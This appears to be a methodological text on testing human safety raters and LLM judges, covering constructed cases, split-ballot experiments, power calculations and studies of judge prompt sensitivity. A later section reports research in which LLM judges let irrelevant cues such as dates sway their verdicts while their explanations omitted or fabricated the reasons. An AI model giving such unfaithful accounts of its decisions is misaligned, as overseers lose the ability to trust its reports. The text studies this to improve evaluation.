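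Follow-up questions should ask people what they counted rather than whether they had trouble, because people who give a vague answer often see nothing wrong with it. Cannell and colleagues asked about difficulties in recalling the information for 15 questions, such as how hard it was to answer. These probes revealed substantial trouble with only one question, although the behavior codes suggested trouble with ten.

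In the dog example, a debriefing could show each rater the plain refusal again, along with the label they gave it. Raters would first answer an open question, "What made you choose this label?", and then a closed one, "Were you judging the user's request, the model's response, or both?" If the closed question came first, its options would suggest an answer to the open one.

Like other reports given after the task, answers to debriefing questions may describe how raters think they should have decided rather than how they did. The results therefore estimate only how many raters report each reading of the criterion. A constructed case avoids this problem because raters must apply the criterion instead of describing it.

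### Constructed cases in surveys and rating tasks

DeMaio and colleagues point out that vignettes, or constructed cases, let survey researchers test situations that would rarely come up in a small trial.

The designers of the Current Population Survey used vignettes to find out what people meant by "work." *An Application of Rasch Analysis to Questionnaire Design* (Martin, Campanelli and Fay, 2007) reports on a 1988 debriefing study with about 2,300 respondents. The vignettes used in the survey's redesign described people who, for example, volunteered, helped in a family business at home, prepared to open a business or did casual jobs. Respondents said whether the survey should count each person as working. Their answers showed how broadly they understood the word and which parts of the official definition they understood least. DeMaio and colleagues add that the results were similar when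 different people judged the same vignettes at different times, alongside the same survey question.

Survey respondents normally report on their own lives, so a vignette changes their task to classifying a stranger's. Raters already classify other people's conversations, so researchers can mix constructed outputs with real ones without announcing them. Vignettes may therefore suit rating tasks even better than surveys, although this is an inference from how the tasks work, not an experimental result.

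### A two-by-two set for the dog example

In the dog example, raters should judge only the response. To find out what a rater actually judges, the team can vary the harm in the request and the harm in the response separately, which gives four cases.

| | Harmless response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | A user asks how often to walk a dog, and the model gives sensible advice. | A user asks how to sleep despite a neighbor's barking dog, and the model suggests poisoning the dog. |
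| **Harmful request** | A user asks how to poison a neighbor's dog, and the model refuses. | A user asks how to poison a neighbor's dog, and the model explains how. |

When a constructed case pairs a harmless request with a harmful response, the harm has to be obvious. If the response recommended a human painkiller for a dog, some raters would label it safe because they didn't know the drug is toxic to dogs. The team could easily mistake their lack of knowledge for a misreading.

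Each way of reading the criterion produces its own pattern of labels.

| What the rater counts as unsafe | Both harmful | Only the request harmful | Only the response harmful | Neither harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful response (intended) | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| A harmful request | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Harm in either one | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Only harm that the user asked for | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

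All four readings give the same labels when both parts are harmful or neither is, so those two cases can reveal careless raters but can't separate the readings. Separating all four takes both of the other cases. The plain refusal identifies raters who consider the request, and the suggestion to poison the barking dog shows whether they also consider the response.

This difference can affect a published rate, though it would not have done so in the constructed evaluation of 1,000 outputs, which contained no harmful responses to harmless requests. Raters who judged only the request and raters who counted harm in either part would have marked the same 300 items unsafe. But if a model gave harmful responses to harmless requests, only the raters who counted harm in either part would mark those items unsafe.

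Raters can label four cases in 16 possible patterns, using two labels. Four of these patterns match readings that the team has thought of. The other 12 suggest carelessness, confusion of the two labels or a reading that the team has not thought of.

A slip can also look like a misreading. If a rater with the intended reading has a 5% chance of mislabeling any item, a single slip will produce exactly the "either one" pattern 4.3% of the time, so about four in a trial of 100 such raters would appear to misread the criterion. Using three examples of each kind and taking each rater's majority label for each kind reduces the chance to about 0.7%, but requires 12 extra items per rater. These items should cover different topics and appear far apart, because raters who see four dog stories in a row may guess what the team is testing.

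The set reveals any of these readings in nearly every rater who holds it, whereas an interviewer may overlook a misreading. A trial with 58 raters would therefore have about a 95% chance of revealing a misreading that affects 5% of raters, and it would take each rater only a few more minutes.

The team can't tell from the labels alone why a rater's answers fit a pattern. For example, the rater who objects to polite refusals of cruel requests also matches the "either one" pattern. A firm refusal without friendly phrases is less likely to draw that objection. The team can also ask the debriefing questions of everyone who marked the refusal unsafe, which takes fewer interviews than debriefing all the raters and is more informative than choosing some at random.

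The set also tests only the readings its designer had in mind. The raters in the image study who took distorted faces as a sign of harm could have labeled all four kinds of case correctly. Comments and a few cognitive interviews can suggest other readings, and the team can write a new pair of cases for each.

The same cases can be adapted for an LLM judge. The team can run each case many times and in many versions, because the judge may react to a word such as "poison" regardless of whether it appears in the user's message or the model's response. Some versions should therefore describe the harm without the obvious words, and some harmless versions should include them, for example in a request for help after a dog has swallowed poison. If the judge's labels depend on these words rather than on whether the response is harmful, the pattern of labels will change between versions. A consistent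 pattern shows which rule best describes the judge's labels on these cases, though the judge may not have applied that rule to reach them.

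## Split-ballot experiments on raters and on LLM judges

A split-ballot experiment randomly assigns raters to different wordings of a criterion and compares their labels. This measures how much the wording shifts the rate in a real evaluation. Constructed cases can show which reading of the criterion a rater applies, but not the size of that shift.

In the constructed evaluation of 1,000 outputs, version A might say "mark unsafe if the response is harmful," and version B might add "judge only the response, even if the request is harmful." If raters misread version A in 30% of ratings and version B in 5%, the first group will mark 16% of the outputs unsafe and the second 11%. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences. If the team gave version A to last month's raters and version B to this month's, the five-point gap could come from differences in the raters or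 their training. Each rater should see only one version, because someone who has read the extra sentence in version B can't forget it when using version A.

### What a difference between versions proves

Presser and colleagues credit the survey methodologist Floyd Fowler with three ways to evaluate such an experiment. Researchers can compare the distributions of answers, check the answers against a standard, or compare how usable the versions are, for instance by behavior coding.

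*More on the Value of Split Ballots* (Fowler, 2004) illustrates the first approach with six pairs of questions. Researchers had tested the questions in cognitive interviews and written alternatives where they found problems. About 340 people answered each version of the questions on chronic conditions, and 75 to 79 answered each version of the others.

| What differed between the versions | First version | Second version |
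|---|---|---|
| Ever had "at least 12 drinks" in a year, or an average of "more than one drink per month" | 71% yes | 53% yes |
| Days of drinking in the last 30 days, or usual frequency over the past year | 2.6 days | 5.3 days |
| Days with strenuous tasks at home, with or without examples of such tasks | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| Dental visit in the last six months, with or without a list of types of dentist | 60% | 57% |
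| Chronic condition, asking first about conditions or first about doctor visits and medicine | 38% yes | 56% yes |
| Injury caused by one's own driving, in one question or in three steps | 8% yes | 2% yes |

The two questions in the first row are almost equivalent, since only someone who drank exactly 12 drinks should answer them differently. Fowler thinks some people took "per month" to mean that they had to drink every month. He also doubts that even an expert could have predicted that examples would affect answers about strenuous tasks but not about dental care. However, the sample is too small to show that examples make no difference for dental care, because the three-point gap is compatible with a true difference of up to 18 points in the same direction or 12 in the other.

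A difference in distributions shows that the wording matters, but not which version is right. Fowler uses the interviews to decide. He prefers the version that produced more reports of chronic conditions, because the interviews had shown that people disagree about what counts as a "condition." For driving injuries he prefers the version that produced fewer reports, because people had overlooked parts of the long question. He calls the driving difference statistically significant, but it amounts to about six people against one or two, and a standard test for such small counts does not find it significant.

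Comparing each version's labels with a standard, such as the author's own labels for a set of outputs, can identify the better version. In the constructed evaluation, version A produces 60 wrong labels and version B produces 10. Usability is separate from accuracy, since raters might take longer over version B or return to the guidelines more often and still label more accurately.

Two versions with the same fault will show no difference. Suppose version C says "mark unsafe if the response could cause harm," and 30% of its ratings reflect the same misreading as in version A. Both groups report an unsafe rate of 16%, which is six points too high. The totals can also match when the mistakes differ. A version that fixes the misreading but leads raters to mark 60 harmless safety warnings as unsafe would again produce 16%. Comparing the versions separately for refusals and for other outputs would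 reveal the difference.

### How many raters an experiment needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a difference between 30% unsafe under one version and 35% under the other. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If each rater labels one output, the number of raters per version is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

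Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 0.30 and 0.35, which average 0.325, the numerator is (1.298 + 0.557)², or about 3.441. Dividing by 0.05² gives 1,377 raters per version, or 2,754 in total. Halving the difference to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the number of raters needed. With 78 people per version, about as many as in most of Fowler's examples, an experiment has 80% power only for differences at least as large as that between 30% and 52%.

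Raters usually label many outputs, and ratings by the same person are not independent. Someone who misreads the criterion on one refusal will probably misread it on the next. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between raters. If each rater labels *m* outputs, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of:

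1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If 30% of the raters in the constructed evaluation always judge both the request and the output, those raters mark 30% of outputs unsafe and the others mark 10%. This gives a *ρ* of about 0.06. The table uses this value for the comparison of 30% with 35%, but a real project would need to estimate its own.

| Outputs per rater | Raters per version | Ratings per version |
|---|---|---|
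| 1 | 1,377 | 1,377 |
| 10 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 50 | 109 | 5,450 |
| 200 | 90 | 18,000 |

Asking each person for 50 labels instead of ten saves about a hundred raters per version, but going from 50 to 200 saves only 19. The team needs at least 83 raters per version, however many outputs each person labels. These figures assume that raters label different outputs. If both groups label the same outputs, the team needs somewhat fewer raters, because outputs that are hard to judge affect both groups.

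### Comparing two prompts on the same outputs

An LLM judge can label every output under both versions, because separate calls share no context. The team can then study only the outputs whose label changes.

Suppose a judge marks 300 of 1,000 outputs unsafe under prompt A and 350 under prompt B, with 60 outputs changing from safe to unsafe and ten changing the other way. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired labels, divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives (60 − 10) / √70, or about 6.0. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 outputs with the same unsafe rates would give only 2.4. If labels change in these proportions, about 220 outputs are enough for 80% power, but the team needs about 780 if 15% of labels change in one direction and 10% in the other.

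The number of changed labels matters even when the total number of unsafe labels stays the same. If 100 outputs change from unsafe to safe and 100 others change from safe to unsafe, the two prompts produce different labels for a fifth of the outputs. Some labels also change by chance when a judge repeats a task, so the team should first run one prompt twice and count how many labels change. The paired result applies only to the judge that produced it, so rating 10,000 outputs with one model doesn't show how the new prompt would affect another model's labels.

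### Whole packages and single changes

Some experiments compare two instruments that differ in many ways at once. When researchers revised the US Survey of Income and Program Participation, they randomly assigned respondents to the old questionnaire or the new one. According to Presser and colleagues, people given the new version skipped fewer questions, and the main estimates of income and assets hardly changed. But the new interview took longer, and at first more people declined to take part. These disappointing results could be explained by the new version's extra topics or by the interviewers' familiarity with the old version, which some could "administer in their sleep."

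A package comparison, which tests all the changes together, is enough to decide whether to adopt the new version. Roger Tourangeau objects that it does not show which change had which effect, so other designers learn little from it. He recommends factorial designs, which test every combination of the changes. In a hypothetical case, a team considers adding a sentence ("judge only the response") and a worked example of a safe refusal. The cells show the share of outputs that raters mark unsafe. The true rate is 10%.

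| | Without the worked example | With the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the sentence** | 16% | 12% |
| **With the sentence** | 12% | 11% |

A package comparison would show only that the two changes together lower the rate from 16% to 11%. The factorial design shows that either change alone lowers it by four points, to 12%. Every rater also contributes to the test of both changes, so the 2,754 raters from the earlier calculation, split across four versions, would test the average effect of each change about as well as an experiment on that change alone. Detecting an interaction, where the effect of one change depends on the other, takes about four times as many raters for a difference of the same size.

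*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a factorial experiment on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Six models responded to each request, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled the responses under 12 prompts. Zhang told the judge to check each response claim by claim in half the prompts and to judge it as a whole in the other half. Half of each set also gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior.

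The measured rate of harmful responses from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt. The two planned factors had small average effects. Judging responses as a whole instead of claim by claim raised the rate by about three points, and leaving out the persona raised it by 1.5. Rewording a prompt without changing either factor moved the rate for DeepSeek V3 by up to 20.1 points. With only one wording for each combination of factors, Zhang might have compared a claim-by-claim prompt that gave 13.3% with a whole-response prompt that gave 37.4% and attributed the gap to the structure, even though another wording of the claim-by-claim prompt gave 33.3%. An experiment on judge prompts therefore needs several wordings of each version.

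Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category, including weapons and cybercrime, varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it accounts for roughly ten of the 12 points by which the average for all six models moved. A definition based on "actionable information" fits a recipe for a weapon better than a page copied from a novel, so ambiguity in the criterion may explain much of the variation. Zhang had no human labels and does not claim to know which prompt was right.

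In a supplementary run, Zhang changed both the judge and the prompt wording, which made comparisons between judges misleading. Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judges and gave GLM-5 the third wording of every combination. GLM-5 marked an average of 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet on different prompts, and Zhang describes GLM-5's rates as systematically higher. But Sonnet had averaged 17.0% on GLM-5's four prompts in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was the more lenient judge when the wording was the same.

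### Five layouts for the same annotation task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) applied the split-ballot method to data annotation and examined how the task version affected models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned 917 US crowd workers to five versions of a task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Each worker labeled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, after reading the same kind of tutorial with definitions and examples. All five groups covered the same 3,000 tweets, and three people labeled each tweet in each version.

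| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

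Raters who answered both questions on one screen used each label least often. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Among raters who went through all their tweets twice, those who started with the question about offensive language applied that label more often than those who ended with it. Fatigue in the second round is one possible reason.

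Kern and colleagues also report a significant difference between 29.6% and 28.2% hate speech in the two-screen versions. This is less convincing than the larger gaps because it is barely significant at the 5% level in a simple test that treats every rating as independent, even though each person contributed up to 50 ratings.

The majority labels for individual tweets also differed between versions. Krippendorff's alpha between versions ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have arisen anyway, because different people labeled the tweets in each version. Giving one of the versions to a second group of raters would have shown how much.

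Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classifying text, separately on the labels from each version. They tested the classifiers on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on non-offensive tweets) was 77.2% after training on the one-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% after training on the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The classifiers sometimes disagreed about the same tweet, most often when one had been trained on the one-screen labels for offensive language.

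These effects are modest. The experiment had no correct labels to compare against, because Kern and colleagues saw no reason to think the tweets' original labels were more correct than the new ones. It therefore shows that layout affects labels and classifiers, but not which layout is best. The experiment concerned data annotation, but if safety raters react similarly, a change of layout could move a published rate by several points even if the criterion stayed the same.

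### Twelve task designs for seven language models

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research has proposed four criteria for evaluating generative AI in survey research. The table gives approximate definitions from *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The last column is an extrapolation to LLM judges in safety evaluation.

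| Criterion | Question | Check for a safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the model do the intended task and not a similar one? | See whether it labels harm in the response or harm in the request |
| Performance | How well does it do the task, by measures relevant to that task? | Compare its labels with the author's |
| Sensitivity | Do the results change much when prompts, data or models vary slightly? | Compare several reasonable versions |
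| Reliability | Are the results consistent when the same process runs again? | Repeat the same prompt on the same outputs |

The task force wants researchers to establish validity and performance before using a model's output in an analysis. It adds that high sensitivity can be a sign that the model isn't doing the intended task at all.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, used these criteria in an experiment on the same 3,000 tweets. They measured reliability and sensitivity, used the human labels as a reference for performance, and left validity aside. Seven models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families labeled every tweet under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs combined three choices:

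- The model labeled offensive language first, hate speech first, or each in a separate call.
- It received one tweet at a time or six together.
- It gave labels alone or labels with a confidence score from 0 to 100%.

The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the experiment did not test rewording of the kind that Zhang studied.

When a model repeated the same design, the median kappa between its labels was 0.91. When the same model used two different designs, the median was 0.76. This gap probably understates the effect of the design, because the 0.76 figure compares majority labels from three runs, which removes some of the random variation. The median agreement with the human majority label was 0.54. A team that tested its judge only by rerunning the same design would therefore see high consistency without learning how another reasonable design would change the labels.

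The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. Reiter and colleagues calculated how uncertain an estimated share became as they added sources of variation. The table gives the 95% margins in percentage points.

| Sources of variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Sampling and repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
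| Sampling, runs and task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Sampling, runs, task design and choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

The total variance is 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. With ten times as many tweets, the sampling variance would be a tenth as large and these multiples almost ten times higher, although the instrument would be no less stable. The margins are therefore easier to apply to another project than the multiples.

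No single correction works for all the models. Presenting six tweets together raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for the other four. It lowered the share labeled as offensive language by an average of 5.9 percentage points, but much of that came from a 20-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models. Excluding that model, the average drop is about 3.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B was also by far the least consistent when it repeated a design.

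### Whether models are more sensitive than people

Reiter and colleagues compared how much the models' results varied across task designs with how much human raters' results varied across five versions of the task. The human raters gave no confidence scores, so the closest comparison uses the six model designs without them. On offensive language, the standard deviation of the measured share was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people, a ratio of 1.4. On hate speech, it was 5.1 for the models and 2.7 for people, a ratio of 1.9. Across all 12 designs, the models' standard deviations rise to 5.6 and 5.7, so using all of them makes the difference between models and people look larger than it is in the matched comparison.

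Even the matched comparison has two weaknesses. The models and the people worked with different sets of versions. Also, each human figure averages about 180 raters, whose individual reactions partly cancel out, while the model figures include each model's own reaction to a design, so an individual person might be as changeable as an individual model. The comparison is still useful for an evaluation team, since teams often use many raters but only one judge.

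People and models also reacted in opposite directions. Asking people for both labels together lowered the share they labeled offensive by 6.0 points, while asking models for both in one call, with offensive language first, raised their share by 2.7 points. A pretest with human raters can reveal that a layout or definition is risky, but it can't predict how a particular model will respond. Reiter and colleagues conclude that researchers must test the model they intend to use.

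### Why confidence scores are no substitute

If an LLM judge's stated confidence showed which of its labels were unstable, a team might skip the experiment and review only the low-confidence labels. Reiter and colleagues checked this by comparing stated confidence with how often the judge's label matched another label. For example, if a model reports 90% confidence for a group of labels and 70% of them match a human rater's, the gap is 20 percentage points.

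The average gap was 7 to 10 points when the other label came from a second run of the same design, and 5 to 6 points when it came from another design. When the other label came from an individual human rater, the gap was 22 points for offensive language and 16 for hate speech. A model's confidence is therefore a much better measure of how well its labels agree with each other than of how well they agree with people's labels.

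Confidence also depends on the instrument. When the models received the same tweets in groups of six, their average confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 points. Asking for a score also changed the labels, raising the share of offensive language by 2.3 points and lowering the share of hate speech by 1.0.

Low confidence can help a team find the labels most likely to change between designs, although Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence does not measure stability across designs. In their results, when a tweet whose label changed between designs was paired with one whose label stayed the same, GPT-5.4 had lower average confidence on the changed one about 93% of the time. For the other models the figure ranged from 68% to 93%; chance would give 50%. Low confidence doesn't show in which direction the labels would change or by how much the overall rate would move.

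### When a new definition changes little

A judge may also give the same labels under two versions of a prompt because it hardly uses the part that differs. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges different definitions of safety, or none. Removing the standard definition changed the judges' accuracy by at most two percentage points. The judges mostly labeled users' requests, but results were similar for models' responses.

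To test whether the judges were following the definition, Alloula and colleagues changed its content. One variant counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another was so strict that it counted even a neutral question about where to find help with self-harm as unsafe. On 779 requests in four languages, the new rules required the judges to change more than 15% of their labels, but they changed only about 5%. They had apparently relied on a notion of safety from their training that happened to match the standard definition, so the earlier result may not mean that the definition is clear.

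The judges could follow unfamiliar rules. When the definition declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges labeled every test item correctly, although some, including the Claude models, made many mistakes on requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense. The judges also made more than twice as many of the required changes when Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may follow definitions more closely.

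An experiment on a judge prompt should therefore include a version that ought to change some labels in a known way. If those labels stay the same, the judge isn't following the text, and finding no difference between the other versions means little. Taken together with Zhang's experiment, the result is worrying because rewordings that were supposed to mean the same thing moved some rates a great deal, while real changes to the rule had too little effect.

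### Rubrics written for one request

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of judge prompt against human labels for 236 responses. The first was a generic safety prompt. The second added a detailed definition of the relevant harm category. The third contained a rubric that a language model wrote for the specific request. These rubrics listed an average of 4.5 concrete harms to look for, with exemptions for each, such as an explicit refusal. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

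| Judge | Generic prompt | Category definition | Request-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

As in the experiment by Alloula and colleagues, adding a general definition made little difference, but the specific rubric helped all three judges. The rubric also raised agreement between pairs of judges, from kappas of 0.56–0.77 with the generic prompt to 0.83–0.86.

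A paired test gives a rough check on the gains, even without a list of which labels changed. Hy3 made 30 errors with the generic prompt and 11 with the rubric. In the least favorable case, it misjudged no response under both prompts, so its correctness changed on 41 responses. McNemar's test then gives (30 − 11) / √41, or 3.0, which is clearly significant. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same calculation gives 12 / √58, or 1.6, so its smaller gain could be due to chance.

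This experiment can support a preference for one version, which Zhang's could not, because it uses human labels as a standard. But the rubric names particular harms, lists exemptions and is long, at about 4,000 characters on average, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these features. Testing rubrics with and without the exemptions would show whether the exemptions help.

### Criteria that change one another's scores

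When a rubric has several items, the judge's verdict on one item can depend on the others in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it in four ways: moving from one item to the full list, comparing a smaller set with a larger one, changing the order, and adding irrelevant items. The response and the item of interest stay the same throughout.

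One test used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, each with its own checklist. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of items whether it judged them alone or together with the rest of the checklist (up to ten items). All the verdicts on a checklist stayed the same for only 36% of conversations, because even a small chance of a change on each item adds up over a list. Random variation can't explain the result, since each model's repeated evaluations matched at least 98% of the time.

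The effect grew with the length of the list. On a set of research questions with scores from 0 to 4, the average gap between an item's score alone and its score in a list rose from 0.20 with two items to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the items also changed scores. For Qwen3-14B, all the scores for an answer stayed the same in only 26% of cases.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses verdicts on items judged separately to train judges to be more consistent. These verdicts don't always agree more with those of the reference judge, GPT-4.1, than verdicts on items judged together. On the medical checklists, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of items when it judged them separately and on 77.3% when it judged them together. Llama-3.1-8B also agreed more when it judged items together, while the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly more when they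 judged items separately. Because GPT-4.1 is also a language model, these comparisons can't establish which verdicts are right.

None of these datasets measured safety, but a safety judge that applies several criteria in one call could have the same problem. If a team adds a privacy criterion to a prompt that already asks about violence, the measured rate of violent responses may change even though the violence criterion is the same. The team could check for this by running the old and new prompts on the same outputs.

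## Asking an LLM judge how it read a criterion

When a human rater marks a safe refusal "unsafe," an interviewer can ask what she was judging. A team can ask an LLM judge the same question thousands of times at little cost and will usually get a fluent answer. But Ericsson and Simon's conditions for trusting a verbal report concern human memory, so evidence for trusting a model's answer has to come from experiments on models.

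### Three kinds of text

A judge can produce reasoning before its verdict, a justification after it, or a paraphrase of the criterion written without seeing any item. The table gives made-up examples from a judge that counts the user's request against the response. The item in the first two rows is the refusal to help poison a neighbor's dog.

| Text | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
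| Reasoning before the verdict | "The user wants to kill a dog. That is a harmful aim, so this is unsafe." | Which parts of the item led to the verdict |
| Justification after the verdict | "I chose 'unsafe' because the exchange is about poisoning an animal." | A reason for the label that the team can test |
| Paraphrase without an item | "Flag any exchange that involves harm." | A possible reading of the criterion, before any labels exist |

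Reasoning that the judge writes before its verdict is the closest equivalent to a think-aloud. A language model generates each piece of text based on the earlier ones, so this reasoning can affect the verdict, while a justification written afterward cannot.

Either text can serve as a think-aloud only if it reflects the process behind the verdict, asking for it does not change the verdict, and the analyst understands it correctly.

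### Whether the text reflects the process

Researchers can test the first premise by adding something irrelevant to the prompt and checking whether the judge's stated reasons mention it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two responses and then give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one test, they labeled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

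On the factual pairs, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points toward whichever response carried the newer date, and none of its reasons mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative pairs, and its reasons didn't mention dates either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual pairs. On the creative pairs, these figures fell to 0% and 5%, although their choices shifted almost as much as on the factual pairs.

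A judge has no reason to mention a label that did not affect its choice, so the acknowledgment rate should not be expected to reach 100%. But GPT-4o's 30-point shift means that the dates decided many of its choices, and its explanations never mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found no acknowledgment in any of its conditions, but it used the same two measures and similar labels, so it adds little independent support.

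These experiments tested justifications, which *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) separates from the reasoning that comes before an answer. The researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning to make it omit an item it would normally include in a list, then asked why the item was missing. They classed each reply as disclosing the hint's influence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. They concluded that the reasoning affects the answer but the models do not disclose this afterwards. Because the researchers wrote the hint, the experiment shows that reasoning can affect an answer, but not that a model's own reasoning always does.

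An incomplete account can still be partly true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Irrelevant labels may also be an unusually hard test of whether a judge reports what influenced it. A judge might leave out an author's date because it is a poor reason for any verdict, but a judge that thinks the criterion covers the user's request has no obvious reason to leave out the request. This is a conjecture about safety judges. If it holds, an explanation that relies on the request is worth following up, but one that omits the request is only weak evidence that the judge ignored it.

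A judge can also give different explanations for the same verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two summaries of a document. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, and only their labels changed. When a judge's verdict stayed the same, its explanation still changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

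The size of that change is doubtful. By the paper's formula, a change that large means the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two comments on the same summaries. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary or made its tone more confident, explanations changed by only 0.08 to 0.28. The safer conclusion is that labels can alter an explanation without altering the verdict, so a team should not treat a single explanation as a record of how the judge decided.

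### Whether asking changes the verdict

An LLM judge may give different verdicts in a pretest that asks for its reasoning than in an evaluation that does not. Tapwal and colleagues tried three procedures on summaries with equivalent content, where a tie is the right verdict.

| Procedure | Ties |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict with a short explanation | About 0% |
| Evaluate by four named criteria | 71–84% |
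| Collect evidence, score it, then give a verdict | 82–94% |

The procedures differ in more than the amount of reasoning. The published prompt for the second names accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency but still puts the verdict before the explanation, so naming the criteria may explain much of the increase. In the third, the verdict follows from total scores, and two similar summaries can easily get the same total. Whatever the cause, a team that added such instructions only for the pretest would be testing a different instrument from the one it will use.

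An earlier question can also affect a later rating. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations of why a request had been denied. An explanation was valid if changing exactly the facts it named would reverse the denial. One judge, Luna, rated each explanation on several questions. When one prompt contained all the questions, a valid explanation had a 94% chance of getting a higher quality rating than an invalid one, compared with 50% for guessing. When each question had its own prompt, the figure fell to 89%, so part of the quality rating's accuracy had come from the preceding question.

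The simplest precaution is to leave the real prompt unchanged, record the verdict, and ask for a justification in a later message, when the request can no longer affect it. Mentioning the request in the original prompt could change the verdict, just as asking for confidence scores changed labels in the experiment by Reiter and colleagues.

The team should also disregard any new verdict the judge gives in the follow-up. When Tapwal and colleagues showed judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed. A probe such as "Are you sure the response is harmful?" could also change a verdict by suggesting that the first answer was wrong.

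The second premise is not a problem if the real evaluation already requires reasoning before each verdict, because that reasoning is part of the instrument and the team can read it as written.

### Whether the analyst understands the text

Suppose a judge writes, "The user wants to poison a dog, but the reply refuses, so it is safe." An analyst who searches for mentions of the request would count this as a sign of misreading, although the judge based its verdict on the reply. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the same problem for hints, which a model may repeat while ignoring or rejecting them. The paper therefore used a language model to look for statements that the hint had influenced the answer, and compared the results with human annotations.

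| Model reading the explanations | Accuracy | Correct when it reported an influence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 80% |

Nearly two thirds of the admissions that gpt-oss-20b reported were false. The published error rates imply that only about a sixth of the explanations contained an admission, and that each model missed roughly three quarters of those. Accuracy looks respectable because admissions were so rare that a model that never reported one would be right more than 80% of the time. A team that uses a model to sort thousands of explanations should therefore have people read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones.

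Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is valid. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, three judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. The judges barely distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and had a 56% to 62% chance of rating the valid one higher. A true reason can still be insufficient. If a request breaks two rules and the explanation names only one, correcting that one will not get the request approved.

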